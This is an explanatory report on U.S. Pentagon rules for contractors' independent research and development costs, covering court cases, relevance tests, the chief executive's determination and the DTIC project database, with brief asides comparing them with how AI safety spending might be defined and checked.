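On his reading, the dividing line is the date the contract is signed. Before a shipbuilder has a contract, it can charge the design of a new radio antenna for a class of ships to IR&D. Once it signs a contract for a ship that will carry the antenna, it must charge any further design work that goes into that ship to the contract, even if every later ship in the class will use the same antenna. Newport News could therefore keep its IR&D charges for qualifying work done before the contracts of October 1994, including work done after the letter of intent,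 which was only an agreement to keep negotiating.

The company also argued that work needed for several contracts could not be "required in the performance of *a* contract". Ellis pointed out that the first contract would then end the work's status as IR&D and the second would restore it. The company had also signed four separate contracts with Eletson affiliates for four ships, and he saw no reason why the number of contracts should decide who paid for the design. In 1995, a Maryland court had rejected Martin Marietta's related argument that work required by a Navy missile contract could be IR&D if it might help with future contracts. Research nearly always helps with something else, so that test would exclude very little work from IR&D.

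The narrow reading, which counts only explicit requirements, probably wouldn't have helped Newport News either. Its contracts required it to "design, construct, equip and complete" the tankers, and Ellis doubted that most of the charges would have been allowable even under that reading.

The company could still have escaped liability for fraud. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses, but only if it shows that the contractor submitted false claims knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The Department of Justice said in *United States Files Suit Against Newport News Shipbuilding for Alleged Fraud* (2003) that senior staff and Arthur Andersen had warned the company in 1995. Arthur Andersen's surviving outline is more equivocal. In it, the firm called the company's approach "theoretically appropriate", subject to disclosure, but warned that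 the government took the opposite view and that the word "design" in the contract supported the government.

Decades of argument over the definition helped the company, since it's hard to prove that someone knowingly broke a rule whose meaning federal agencies themselves disputed. Ellis left the question for trial in his opinion of August 14, 2003, but six days later the Department of Justice's *Northrop Grumman to Pay $80 Million for Overcharging the U.S.* (2003) announced a settlement with the yard's parent company. The tanker case accounted for $60 million of the $80 million, and an unrelated case about target drones for the rest.

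### ATK Thiokol's rocket motor

ATK Thiokol made the Castor IVA-XL, a rocket motor that straps onto a launch vehicle for extra thrust. When the company moved production from Alabama to Utah in 1995, it decided the motor would sell better with an upgrade. It planned to replace a nozzle material that its supplier no longer made, change the propellant to suit more launch vehicles, and test-fire the result.

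Mitsubishi Heavy Industries became interested in using the motor in a Japanese launch vehicle in 1996. It agreed to pay for adapting the motor to that vehicle but refused to pay for an upgrade that would help ATK sell to others. The contract they signed in October 1998 priced only the adaptation. ATK charged about $5.0 million of adaptation work directly to the contract and put $3.13 million for the upgrade into its indirect costs.

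In March 1999 the Pentagon's contracting officer gave notice that he would disallow the cost of the upgrade. He reasoned that the Mitsubishi contract required the upgrade because ATK could not have supplied the motors without it. ATK replied that nothing in the contract obliged it to do the work. Its disclosed practice was to treat research as an indirect cost unless a contract specifically required the work, a contract paid for it, or the work had no foreseeable benefit beyond one contract. Government officials had reviewed that practice from 1990 to 1997 and found that it complied with the standards. Judge Braden's 2005 Court of Federal Claims decision, *ATK Thiokol, Inc. v. United States*, also describes a 1985 Air Force contract for a missile prototype that required development work but did not pay for it. The company had charged that work to IR&D and B&P with the government's consent.

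Braden ruled for ATK, and the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld her decision in 2010. Bryson, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, found neither side's argument from the wording persuasive, and he found the history inconclusive too. Ellis had treated the committee's rejection of "specifically required" as support for the broad reading, but Bryson noted that the committee had also declined to adopt "implicitly required".

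Bryson settled the matter by looking at bid and proposal costs. Their definition excludes work "required in the performance of a contract", the same wording used for research. For proposals, an official interpretation of CAS 402 distinguishes those that an existing contract specifically requires from all others, and the Federal Circuit had relied on that distinction in an earlier case involving Boeing. Bryson saw no reason to give the same words two meanings in the same regulations, so he concluded that the narrow reading had to apply to research too.

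The government warned that contractors would "game the system" by moving the costs of commercial contracts onto the Pentagon. Bryson answered that the broad reading would assign the whole cost of developing a product to its first sale. Either the first buyer would pay for research that later buyers used, or the contractor would lose money on that sale. He also thought that spreading the cost served the purpose of IR&D, which is to encourage research that benefits many contracts. In ATK's case those other contracts were still hypothetical, since Mitsubishi was the only customer that had bought the motor by July 2004.

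### Bids and factory methods

The exclusion for contract work involves the most money, but IR&D has other boundaries. Under the FAR, technical work that a company does specifically to support a bid or proposal counts as bid and proposal (B&P) work rather than IR&D. ATK had booked the motor upgrade as B&P, but Braden noted that it should have been IR&D because the company wasn't preparing a particular proposal. The mistake didn't change the outcome, since contractors allocate both kinds of cost in the same way.

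A proposal can also fall outside B&P because a contract requires it, as when the Pentagon orders a system and requires the contractor to submit an offer for the next phase. Such a proposal is generally a direct cost of the existing contract, but a contractor may charge all its proposals indirectly if it does so consistently and the result is fair to each contract. A cost can therefore be indirect without being independent. Bryson likewise says that a contractor's established practice may allow it to treat some contractually required research as an indirect cost, but that this doesn't make the research IR&D.

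IR&D also has to be distinguished from manufacturing engineering. The FAR's definition of development excludes work on production methods, tools and equipment that the company doesn't intend to sell. Developing a welding robot as a product can be IR&D, but developing the same robot for the company's own factory is manufacturing and production engineering, which has its own section in the FAR. The technical work might be identical, so the classification depends on what the company intends to do with the result, which may change.

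### How the two readings compare

The decisions for the government in *Newport News* and for the contractor in *ATK Thiokol* are fairly easy to reconcile on their facts. Newport News had promised in writing to design the ships, while ATK had planned its upgrade before Mitsubishi appeared and had a customer that expressly refused to pay for it. Crowell & Moring's *Design Effort Explicitly Excluded From Commercial Contract Work Qualified As IR&D* (2005), a law firm's note to clients, compares the two cases as an example of bad facts making bad law.

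The readings would still divide ATK's costs differently. Under the narrow reading, the entire $3.13 million spent on the upgrade is IR&D. Under Ellis's dividing line, the roughly $1.75 million ATK had spent by September 1998, just before the final contract, could be IR&D, but the remaining $1.4 million or so could not, even though the engineers were continuing the same project. If Mitsubishi's June 1998 purchase order already counted as a contract, only about $1 million would qualify.

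The broad reading is harder to evade through drafting, but it makes the cost of a project depend on when the first customer signs. It also requires an auditor to judge which technical work a company needed to do to deliver. The narrow reading is much easier to apply, because the auditor can mostly read the contract. But the contractor and its customer write that contract, and both may gain by leaving the research out. Bryson's good reasons for spreading research costs over many buyers don't remove this danger. Contractors still have to follow their disclosed practices consistently and keep their costs reasonable, which limits the abuse but doesn't rule it out.

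Defining AI safety spending would raise a similar problem, because some of the testing that makes a model safer is also work a developer must do before selling it. Counting all of this testing would overstate the developer's safety spending, but excluding it would require someone to decide what the developer would have done anyway.

The phrase entered the rules in 1971, but no federal appeals court decided what it meant for research until 2010. The disagreement continued after that decision, *ATK Thiokol*. The Federal Circuit's ruling binds the Court of Federal Claims and the boards that hear contractors' disputes over costs, but the government brings fraud suits in district courts, which don't have to follow it. DCAA's guidance chapter *Independent Research & Development and Bid & Proposal Costs*, in the version online in October 2016, still told auditors to exclude from IR&D any work that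 was necessary to perform a contract but not stated in it, so a contractor that followed the appeals court's reading could still have an auditor challenge its costs.

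## Who decides whether research is relevant to defense

Independent research can be unrelated to defense. A division that makes both missiles and kitchen appliances, for example, can charge the Pentagon a share of its research on both. Since 1970 Congress has expected some link between this research and military needs. Pentagon reviewers used to judge that link, but now the contractor's own chief executive does.

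According to Bethel's *An Overview of DOD Policy for and Administration of Independent Research* (1975), the Pentagon wants contractors to innovate freely, but it also wants reasonable assurance that tax money pays for work of national value and doesn't just enrich the contractor.

### Ceilings and technical reviews

In the early 1960s the armed services and their larger contractors negotiated *advance agreements*, which set how much research cost the government would recognize. Two companies refused to sign unless the Air Force stopped asking them to bear part of the cost. According to Bethel, they gave in when the Air Force told them they would recover nothing without an agreement.

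Section 203 of Public Law 91-441, passed in October 1970, required these agreements for companies that had received more than $2 million from the Pentagon for research and bidding in the previous year. The company submitted its research plan, Pentagon specialists evaluated it, and a negotiator and the company agreed on a dollar ceiling. If they couldn't agree, the regulations limited payment to 75 percent of what the contracting officer thought the company would have received under an agreement. The law also barred payment for work without "a potential relationship to a military function or operation".

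The ceiling limited how much research cost a company could spread over all its customers. For 1972, one contractor proposed a $35 million program and the Navy agreed to a ceiling of about $29.7 million. The company had to absorb anything it spent above that, and the Pentagon paid only its contracts' share of the $29.7 million. GAO reported in 1974 that major contractors had spent $1,051 million on IR&D in 1973. The government accepted $809 million of this, and the Pentagon's share of the accepted amount was $441 million. The ceilings probably explain most of the $242 million that the government did not accept.

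The relevance test had much less effect. GAO's April 1973 report, *Payments For Independent Research And Development And Bid And Proposal Costs*, covered seven contractors that had proposed about 1,500 projects for 1971 and 1972. Pentagon evaluators found a potential military relationship in about 97 percent of them. Rejecting the others did not change the ceilings or the payments.

This was partly because the regulations only required a company's relevant projects to cost at least as much as the Pentagon's share of the accepted total. They did not deduct each irrelevant project from the bill. Suppose a company spent $40 million on research, the ceiling on accepted costs was $35 million, and the Pentagon's share was 60 percent. The Pentagon would pay $21 million, so the company needed $21 million of relevant research and could spend the other $19 million on projects with no relevance to defense.

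The evaluators also disagreed about which work was relevant to defense. The Army accepted one contractor's work on deep-space applications, while the Air Force rejected similar work by another. Navy evaluators approved a study of water and pollution around New York, partly because they thought the Navy had a social responsibility to protect the environment near its bases. The contractor itself saw no military connection in the work. At another company, an Air Force representative and the audit agency judged the same nine bid and proposal projects and agreed on only four. They would have agreed on about four by chance, given how many projects each approved, though nine projects is a tiny sample.

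Technical quality was supposed to affect the ceilings too, but negotiators couldn't say how much difference it made, and GAO found no consistent correlation between ratings and ceilings. A Pentagon council worried in a draft report that a company with an excellent program and an agreeable negotiator would get a lower relative ceiling than one with a poorer program and a more aggressive negotiator.

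The Atomic Energy Commission had a stricter test, which Bethel reproduces. It generally paid for a contractor's research only if technical staff found that the project would benefit the commission's own contract. Under a contract for aluminum-alloy fuel elements, research on aluminum alloys might qualify, but research on beryllium would not. Such a test can exclude projects, but it requires qualified staff to judge each one and leaves much less room for research that the company chooses for its own reasons.

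Even the Pentagon's looser reviews created administrative costs. Four of the seven contractors estimated that the added emphasis on evaluations and relevance had together cost them between $500,000 and more than $1 million, though some companies acknowledged that their management controls had improved. The Pentagon had no records from which to estimate its own costs. Bethel still considered the policy a reasonable balance. He thought major changes would probably do harm, whether the looser rules that industry wanted or the tighter ones that Senator William Proxmire and Admiral Hyman Rickover favored.

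### The "potential interest" test

In December 1991 Congress rewrote *10 USC 2372*, the section of the U.S. Code on contractors' independent research and development costs. The new version let the Pentagon limit payment to work that the Secretary of Defense determined was "of potential interest" to the department. It did not require technical evaluations or advance agreements, and it barred the Pentagon from using these controls to infringe on a contractor's freedom to choose which technologies to pursue.

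The law told the Pentagon to encourage research of potential interest, including research with any of seven purposes:

- better performance from future weapons
- lower costs for military systems
- a stronger defense industrial and technology base
- greater industrial competitiveness for the United States
- the development of critical technologies
- wider use of technologies with both military and civilian applications
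- environmental benefits, such as cleanup and pollution reduction

A company could defend almost any commercially promising project as a contribution to American competitiveness. According to GAO, the statute gave the seven purposes as examples of research to encourage, but the Pentagon's regulations used them as the categories of allowable research for major contractors. Contracting officers had to decide whether projects were of potential interest to the Pentagon.

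Congress phased out the ceilings gradually. For fiscal years 1993 through 1995, the law let the Pentagon keep a temporary limit on what major contractors could recover for research and bidding together:

$$\text{limit} = A \times \bigl(1 + 0.05 + \min(g, i)\bigr)$$

Here $A$ is the contractor's allowable cost in the previous year, $g$ is the projected growth in its spending and $i$ is the expected inflation rate. The last term is zero if spending isn't growing. If the Pentagon had allowed a company $100 million the year before, and the company planned to spend 10 percent more in a year of 3 percent inflation, its limit would be $108 million. The Secretary could waive the limit, and the law set no limit after 1995.

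### The Kendall Rule

During the 1990s the Pentagon also cut back its technical discussions with industry, partly to protect contractors' independence. By 2010 it acknowledged that it knew too little about their research and about how much its payments had improved military capabilities.

In November 2016, the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2016) began requiring major contractors to discuss each new research project with a Pentagon employee who knew about related work and opportunities. The contractor had to do this before spending anything on the project, then enter the employee's name and the date in the database of research projects. If it skipped these steps, the project's costs were not allowable, meaning the department would not pay them. People in the Pentagon and industry called this the Kendall Rule, after Frank Kendall, then the department's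 head of acquisition.

The purpose was to let each side know what the other was doing and to give companies some feedback on the relevance of their plans. The employee did not have to approve the project, and the contractor did not have to record what anyone said. The department originally proposed that contractors also add a summary of results to their annual updates, but dropped this from the final rule.

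Several of the nine respondents to the draft thought the rule would harm innovation. One predicted that companies would shift toward projects that seemed to interest identifiable officials, making it harder to pursue early-stage ideas. The Department of Defense replied that the meeting was "not a de facto approval process". That describes the text accurately but doesn't really answer the objection, because a company still had to find an official willing to discuss the project. This would probably be easier for an improvement to something the Pentagon already buys than for an idea that no office is working on.

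Respondents also asked what would happen if no official would meet them, since the contractor alone would bear the cost. The department named an office that contractors could contact, but the final rule set no deadline for that office to respond. Two respondents wanted a dollar threshold to exempt small projects. The department refused because a threshold would depend on speculative estimates of each project's cost. Major contractors therefore needed a meeting for even the smallest study.

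Some respondents argued that the rule broke the 1991 law by bringing back technical reviews that Congress had rejected. The department replied that it had the power to collect information about the progress of contractors' research programs. This answer was rather weak because projects that hadn't started had no progress to report.

The rule was in force for ten months. On September 14, 2017, the Pentagon's director of defense pricing, Shay Assad, told contracting officers to stop requiring the meetings, according to the accounting firm PBMares. Contractors still had to list their projects in the database. The Pentagon removed the meeting requirement from its regulations in 2018 because companies had complained about the burden, according to GAO.

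### The chief executive's determination

Congress had already changed the underlying law by the time Assad suspended the rule. Section 824 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2017, which became law seven weeks after the Kendall Rule took effect, removed the Pentagon's power to pay only for research of potential interest to it. The current provision, section 3762 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, bars regulations from infringing on a contractor's choice of technologies if the contractor's chief executive determines that the spending will advance the Pentagon's needs for future technology and advanced capability.

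This protection is probably stronger in practice than the one in the 1991 law, because the contractor can satisfy the condition itself and the Secretary no longer judges whether the research is of interest. It is narrower as written, since the 1991 law had no such condition. The newer law also requires the Pentagon to treat IR&D costs as fair, reasonable and allowable, although the regulations may include controls to ensure that the money went to IR&D.

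The new regulations were supposed to cover costs from October 2017 onward, but the Pentagon didn't finish them until January 2023. In mid-2020 GAO found that the old limit, with its seven purposes, was still in effect.

A 2021 draft would have made certain contractors submit a statement that their chief executive had determined that the research was relevant to defense. One objection was that the law didn't require chief executives to make determinations, and another was that payment might depend on the form of the statement rather than its substance. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2023) dropped the requirement because the law didn't call for a submission. It also ended the contracting officer's duty to decide whether projects were of potential interest to the department.

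The Department of Defense turned down most of the other requests. Several respondents called the standard ambiguous, subjective or impractical. One objected that nobody can know what research "will" achieve and suggested "are reasonably expected to" instead. The department kept the wording because it came from the statute. Companies also asked to delegate the determination, but the department answered that the law assigns it to the chief executive, whatever that person's formal title.

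Contracting officers have used a revised text, the Department of Defense's *DoD RFO Deviation Part 31*, since February 2026. It is an interim measure until formal rulemaking, according to *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*, a law firm's summary. The revised text keeps the chief executive's determination but sets no form or deadline for it, and doesn't require the contractor to write it down or file it. It also doesn't require the chief executive to assess each project. It refers only to the *amount* of research cost that the chief executive determines will advance the Pentagon's technology and capability, so a single determination for the whole program would apparently be enough.

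The chief executive must judge whether research is relevant in light of the needs that the Pentagon has communicated. The Department of Defense's *DoD RFO Deviation Part 42*, in use since March 2026, makes the research and engineering office responsible for communicating them. The office does this by posting information online about upcoming meetings and "communities of interest", groups of technical experts in areas such as cyber and space. Because the needs are described so broadly, the chief executive has wide discretion.

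The current rules set no negotiated ceiling, but they do keep a cap. The Pentagon will allow the lesser of two amounts: its contracts' share of the contractor's total research costs, or the amount covered by the chief executive's determination. Suppose two companies each spend $40 million on research:

| Amount the chief executive's determination covers | Cap if Pentagon contracts carry 60 percent of research costs | Cap if they carry 95 percent |
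|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $24 million | $38 million |
| $30 million | $24 million | $30 million |
| $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |

The company with more outside customers can leave $16 million of research out of the determination without losing anything. A company that works almost entirely for the Pentagon faces the tightest cap, but it is also the least likely to do research unrelated to defense.

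Listing projects in the database is a separate condition of payment that applies only to major contractors, but the wording of the cap isn't limited to them.

### What the determination can verify

An auditor can ask whether the chief executive made a determination and how much cost it covered. If the company that does 95 percent of its work for the Pentagon claims $38 million, but its chief executive's determination covered only $30 million, the auditor can question the other $8 million. Even this check is harder than it needs to be, because the rules don't require the chief executive to put the determination in writing.

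It is much harder to check whether the determination is correct, because it is a forecast about research whose results nobody knows yet. A failed project doesn't prove that the forecast was dishonest. Including a doubtful project can raise the cap but never lower it, so almost every chief executive has a financial reason to include almost everything, whether or not it is useful to defense. The Pentagon therefore learns very little about the research from the determination.

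A false determination could still carry some risk for the company. Under 10 U.S.C. § 3747, a company official must certify that, to the best of the official's knowledge and belief, all the indirect costs in a settlement proposal are allowable. If internal messages showed that the chief executive knew a project was useless to defense, the company could have trouble defending that certification. But the Newport News tanker case showed how hard it is to prove that a company knowingly broke an unclear rule, and the phrase "will advance the needs" of the Pentagon is at least as unclear as "required in the performance of a contract". If the head of an AI company made a similar declaration about its safety spending, outsiders would know who was responsible for the figure, but they would still need a way to check it.

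The government has good reason to want more than this, since it pays billions of dollars a year for the research. GAO also warns that if the Pentagon doesn't know what contractors are working on, it may duplicate their projects or miss gaps when it plans its own. By GAO's count, 38 percent of the projects that contractors completed in 2018 matched the Pentagon's modernization priorities. Matching those priorities is a narrower test than the one chief executives apply.

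Contractors argue that the research is valuable because it is independent. Officials tend to know their current needs, but a company may see a possibility that no office has asked for. One respondent to the Kendall Rule also pointed out that companies can redirect a project quickly after a discovery or a shift in the market or the defense environment. The argument is plausible, but when companies told GAO in 1973 that the relevance test might suppress innovative research, neither they nor their trade association could offer specific evidence. Nearly every project passed the test, so any harm would have had to come mainly from companies avoiding projects they expected the Pentagon to reject.

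Because of the same leniency, the Pentagon gave up little real screening when it handed the decision to chief executives. It lost more earlier, when it stopped the technical reviews in which its specialists visited companies to examine the research. The Pentagon can still learn what contractors are doing without choosing their projects, as long as payment doesn't depend on an official's opinion or availability. The current rules try to do this mainly through the database, where major contractors must describe their projects to get paid.

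## The Pentagon's database of contractor research projects

Since January 30, 2012, major contractors have had to list their research projects in a Pentagon database as a condition of payment. DTIC, the Pentagon's technical information center, already had a database of over 175,000 project descriptions, which officials used to find companies with useful expertise and to avoid duplicating industry's work. A senior official told GAO that contractors submitted fewer than 1,000 projects a year before the requirement and 5,000 to 7,000 a year after it.

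The Pentagon gave its reasons in the Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement; Independent Research and Development Technical Descriptions* (2012). It said its retreat from technical discussions with industry in the 1990s had caused "a loss of linkage between funding and technological purpose". It wanted to know about projects while they were under way but still leave contractors free to choose them.

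Only four respondents commented on the draft, but they raised many objections. One was that the law on contractors' research did not require this kind of reporting. The Pentagon replied that the law let it set up regular ways for contractors to report their progress. This argument was stronger here than it later was for the Kendall Rule's meetings, because these projects had already started.

### Which companies have to report

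The draft rule set a $50,000 threshold, but respondents could not tell whether it meant the cost of one project or a company's total for the year. They also thought it far too low. The Pentagon dropped the threshold and applied the rule only to "major contractors", a category already in its regulations.

The current definition is in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 31*, the interim text that contracting officers have used since February 2026. It depends on "covered contracts", which are Pentagon contracts and subcontracts above a minimum size, except fixed-price ones without cost incentives. A company is a major contractor if its divisions allocated more than $11 million of research and bidding costs to covered contracts in the preceding fiscal year. Divisions that allocated less than $1.1 million don't count toward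 the total. Take an invented company with four divisions:

| Division | Research and bidding costs allocated to covered contracts | Counts toward the $11 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | $9 million | Yes |
| Radios | $3 million | Yes |
| Engines | $1 million | No, because it is below $1.1 million |
| Trucks | None, because all its Pentagon contracts have fixed prices | No |

The total is $12 million, so the company has to list the research projects of its missile and radio divisions. The engine and truck divisions are exempt. If the radio division had allocated only $1.9 million, the total would have been $10.9 million and the company would not have had to list any projects.

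The truck division might spend $30 million a year on research, and the Pentagon might pay for much of it through the price of trucks, but none of that research has to appear in the database. The test applies only to costs that the Pentagon reimburses as they arise. That makes sense for a rule about allowable costs, but it leaves a large gap for anyone who wants to know what industry is working on.

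The threshold was already $11 million in 2012, so inflation has gradually brought smaller firms under the rule. DTIC's website for the database adds some confusion. One answer in the Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines a major contractor as a firm that "expends" $11 million or more on research and bidding, which would include the truck division's spending and commercial research.

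Once a company qualifies, it has to list even the smallest projects in its covered divisions. If it cancels a project after spending very little, it still has to submit a two- or three-sentence description to claim the cost.

Smaller contractors may list projects voluntarily, and the Pentagon encourages them to. They have a commercial reason to, since the database shows their work to possible customers. According to the Defense Innovation Marketplace, more than half the projects at one time came from companies that didn't have to report.

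### What an entry contains

The 2012 form asked for the project's title and number, a description, keywords, the expected spending and a *technology readiness level*, a standard rating of how mature a technology is. The department said that year that it needed only an overview of one and a half to two pages. Contractors also place the project in a technical field, and since November 2014 these fields have been the Pentagon's communities of interest.

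A respondent complained that the rule didn't define "project" and that many contractors tracked their research costs by charge number or cost center instead. The Pentagon answered that CAS 420 already made the individual project the basic unit of account, so a company that tracked material research costs any other way was violating the standard. But CAS 420 doesn't define "project" either, so a company that combines several efforts in its ledger will presumably submit one entry for all of them.

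Contractors label each entry as a new start, a follow-on or a completed project. A project that runs for three years produces at least three records. If nothing has changed since the previous year, the company resubmits the same text with a note saying so.

This makes the size of the database hard to interpret. The Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Government Portal* advertises more than 71,130 projects. At 5,000 to 7,000 submissions a year, that is about what counting yearly records would give, so the number of separate projects is probably much smaller. GAO counted 13,679 completed projects for fiscal years 2014 to 2018.

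Entries are due within three months after the end of the contractor's fiscal year. The 2012 rule required only an annual update, and companies were unsure when to file. In February 2014 the Pentagon's procurement office set the three-month limit and gave contractors until the end of fiscal 2014 to catch up on the two previous years. The limit is now part of the regulation. For a company whose year ends on December 31, the database entries are due by March 31 and the claim for the year's actual costs by June 30.

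Classified projects are exempt from reporting to the database. The regulation does not contain this exception, but the Pentagon stated in 2012 that companies should submit only unclassified summaries. For classified work, companies follow whatever procedure their contracting officer had before the rule. GAO found that 38 percent of completed projects matched the Pentagon's priorities, but this figure therefore leaves out classified research, where the share could be quite different.

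### Who may search it

Only the Pentagon's civilian employees and service members can search the entries. They need a government identity card, a direct interest in technology development or science planning, and DTIC's approval. To get approval, they must explain how they plan to use the information. Contractors who work inside Pentagon offices may not see the entries, and their colleagues may not show them. An official who leaks an entry can go to prison under the Trade Secrets Act.

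The public has no access to the database. When respondents asked for protection from Freedom of Information Act requests, the Pentagon said the act's exemption for confidential business information covered the entries. Companies can't look up even their own entries. To correct one, they have to write to the administrator and quote the entry's record number.

Respondents still worried about security, and one cited a 2008 presentation by a Pentagon official about concerns over proprietary information in the database. They suggested encryption and short entries, with interested officials contacting the company for more detail. They also feared that detailed entries might count as disclosure under patent law and force companies to file for patents too early. The Pentagon said that its controls were adequate and that companies could decide how much detail to give. That discretion was a sensible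 way to protect trade secrets, but it also let a company satisfy the rule while revealing very little.

### The penalty for an unlisted project

If a major contractor doesn't list a project in the database, the project's cost is "expressly unallowable", which means that the regulation itself rules it out. The Defense Contract Audit Agency's *Audit Guidance on Allowability of Independent Research and Development* (2014) told auditors to question such costs and recommend penalties. The project's costs for that year stay unallowable even if the contractor submits the entry after the deadline.

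One respondent described the existing remedy for expressly unallowable costs as double damages plus interest. If that is right, a company that charged $4 million of a project to covered contracts but forgot to list the project would lose the $4 million and owe about another $4 million. Auditors may also treat the omission as a sign that the company's accounting system is deficient, or lower the research costs in its forecast rates if they doubt that it will comply.

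The omission makes the project's costs unallowable only under the Pentagon's own rules. It doesn't disallow any part the company charged to another agency's contracts, so auditors may report two overhead rates for the same year.

Industry called this disproportionate. One respondent argued that a missing report would normally be a breach of contract, with consequences that depended on how much it mattered. The Pentagon replied that contracting officers needed the entries to decide whether research was of potential interest to the department, which was then a condition of payment. That was reasonable in 2012, but contracting officers have not had to make this decision since January 2023. The main argument for the sanction therefore no longer applies, although the Pentagon can still say that planners need the information.

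### Why the amounts can't be trusted

The database's requirements are much less strict for dollar amounts. On the form, a company enters the "approximate dollars to be spent" in the fiscal year. For a $3 million project that will use $2 million this year and $1 million the next, the company enters $2 million now and about $1 million in the following year's update. The Pentagon stated in its February 2014 memo that there was "no expectation of reconciliation" between these amounts and the costs that a contractor claims. According to the auditors' guidance, the Pentagon never intended to collect actual project costs and wanted the amounts only to give officials a sense of each project's scale.

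Auditors check that the project is in the database and that its description agrees with the company's accounting records, but they don't compare the dollar amounts. A company could spend $8 million on a project, enter it in March as costing $1, claim the full $8 million in June, and still meet the reporting condition. If it instead entered exactly $8 million but filed a week late, it would lose all the reimbursement on its covered contracts.

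The contractor does have the real figure. CAS 420 makes it keep a ledger for each project, and it has three months after the year ends to read the total off that ledger. The Pentagon used to ask for somewhat more. DTIC's 2004 submission guide, the Department of Defense's *Independent Research & Development*, had separate fields for the previous year's spending and the current year's. Until 2014, the Pentagon's policy was also for its offices to review reports that included actual as well as planned spending.

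There is some case for keeping the two records separate. If the sums had to match, companies would need accountants to approve every entry, and engineers who wanted to tell the Pentagon about their work would be preparing an audit document. But keeping them separate means the database can't be used to check spending. A list of AI safety projects built this way would show a regulator which projects a developer said it was running, but not how much it had spent on them.

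### What GAO found in 2020

GAO read the entries for a random sample of 444 projects completed between 2014 and 2018. Many gave a cost of $1. GAO decided that most of the cost estimates were unreliable and left them out of its analysis.

That decision limits what anyone can conclude from the rest. GAO writes in its concluding chapter that industry invested almost 40 percent of its research funding in technologies related to the Pentagon's priorities. But GAO counted projects, and nobody can convert a share of projects into a share of funding without usable cost data. If the projects related to those priorities were unusually large, their share of funding could be well over half.

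The yearly totals are similarly hard to explain. The number of completed projects fell from 3,403 in 2014 to 2,242 in 2018, while the Pentagon's reimbursements rose from $3.5 billion to $5.3 billion. Companies may have moved to fewer and bigger projects, bundled more work into each entry, or had fewer projects finish in those years. GAO could have told these explanations apart fairly easily if the database had contained reliable costs.

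The descriptions also varied in quality. GAO's reviewers, with help from its scientists and engineers, could not classify 19 percent of the sample as either incremental improvements or riskier "disruptive" research, mostly because the descriptions lacked detail. The unclassified share fell from 31 percent for 2014 to 14 percent for 2018. Companies may have been writing better descriptions, but each year's sample had only about 90 projects.

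Contractors told GAO that their descriptions are thin because the database is unclassified, so they have to leave out anything classified, and because they don't want to expose proprietary information. DTIC officials sympathized but said they could restrict who sees an entry. That only partly addresses the worry about proprietary information, because a company may be uneasy about the Pentagon's own staff, who also deal with its competitors.

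GAO also looked at who was searching the database in 2019, leaving aside DTIC's own searches:

| Who searched | Share of searches |
|---|---|
| Air Force | 56% |
| Defense Contract Audit Agency | 21% |
| Defense Contract Management Agency | 18% |
| Army | 3% |
| Other defense offices | 2% |

The Navy made a negligible share of the searches. The Air Force's research laboratory made 83 percent of the Air Force's searches, or nearly half of all searches. It used the database much as intended under the 2012 rule, to choose projects to discuss at its technical meetings with industry. Outside the Air Force, nearly nine in ten searches came from the two agencies that check and settle costs. The Pentagon had justified the rule mainly as a way to help its technology planners, but most of them were not using the database.

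A 1999 policy told the Pentagon to consider contractors' research when it planned and budgeted for its own, but the department removed that requirement in August 2014, two years after it made reporting compulsory. A senior official disputed this account and said the department had only changed its method, by collecting project summaries in the database. GAO wasn't convinced. It examined four recent science and technology strategies and found no sign in any of them that planners had considered contractors' projects. Another senior official confirmed that planners did not consider these projects in practice.

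GAO recommended that the Pentagon review contractors' research every year as part of its planning. It also asked DTIC to consider adding four items to each entry: the actual cost on completion, the type of research, whether it was incremental or disruptive, and any link to a modernization priority. The communities of interest were a poor substitute for the last item because some priorities, such as artificial intelligence, had no community of their own.

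Contractors disliked the idea of more fields because they expected extra work and feared for their independence. They also doubted that the Pentagon would use the information for planning instead of auditing, and the search figures give that doubt some support.

### What has changed since

The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations. DTIC consulted users in December 2020 and proposed form changes covering all four items, though it described the cost item only as "cost information". The acting head of research and technology endorsed the proposals in June 2021. GAO then closed the recommendation as implemented. This was fair because GAO had asked the Pentagon only to assess the fields and decide.

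It is less clear whether contractors ever saw the fields on the form. In July 2026 the Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Industry Portal* was still directing companies to a guide to the form last updated on January 31, 2017, so DTIC either never added the fields or added them without revising its instructions.

Officials have made less progress on the annual review. They promised a revised policy by June 2022 and then by December 2023. GAO's page still lists the recommendation as open, and its latest entry is from July 2023, when officials said they would start reviewing the policy the following week.

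In August 2025, the Department of Defense's *Rationalization and Transformation of the Defense Technical Information Center* (2025) cut DTIC to 40 civilian positions to save more than $25 million a year. The memo criticized DTIC's "legacy information platform" and ordered a digital overhaul built around artificial intelligence.

Three months later, the portal for reporting projects went offline. *Deadline for Submitting IR&D Project Reporting in DTIC is Rapidly Approaching* (Nalley, 2026) says it was closed from November 2025 to about April 20, 2026, because of cyber vulnerabilities. No evidence connects the closure to the staff cuts, but it suggests the Pentagon was rather optimistic in 2012 when it gave assurance that its controls were adequate.

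The closure also made it impossible for contractors with calendar fiscal years to report by March 31, which they had to do to recover their costs. According to Nalley, a former government auditor who now advises contractors, the Pentagon's pricing and contracting office issued a memorandum on April 9 that moved the deadline to May 31. That gave contractors about six weeks to report after the portal reopened, compared with the usual three months.

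Reporting had also become slower. DTIC used to accept a single file with many projects, but Nalley's clients said they now had to enter each one separately. She adds that an executive-level certification must accompany the reports. The reporting clause in the regulation does not require one, and the Pentagon decided in 2023 not to make companies submit their chief executives' determinations about their research.

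In the summer of 2026 the portal accepted entries only on weekdays from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., while DTIC's security staff scanned it for threats. If it kept the same hours in the spring, the last day to submit entries was Friday, May 29, because the May 31 deadline fell on a Sunday.

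## How auditors check research costs, and what they find

Government auditors check whether a contractor spent what it claims on research, whether the work counts as IR&D, and whether the company divided the cost correctly among its contracts. They don't judge the quality of the research. The checks begin before the company spends the money and can continue for years afterward.

### Forecasts and billing

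The first check comes when a large contractor and the administrative contracting officer negotiate forward pricing rates. DCAA's auditors examine the contractor's forecast, and the contracting officer can also ask for help from DCMA's technical specialists, some of whom are engineers.

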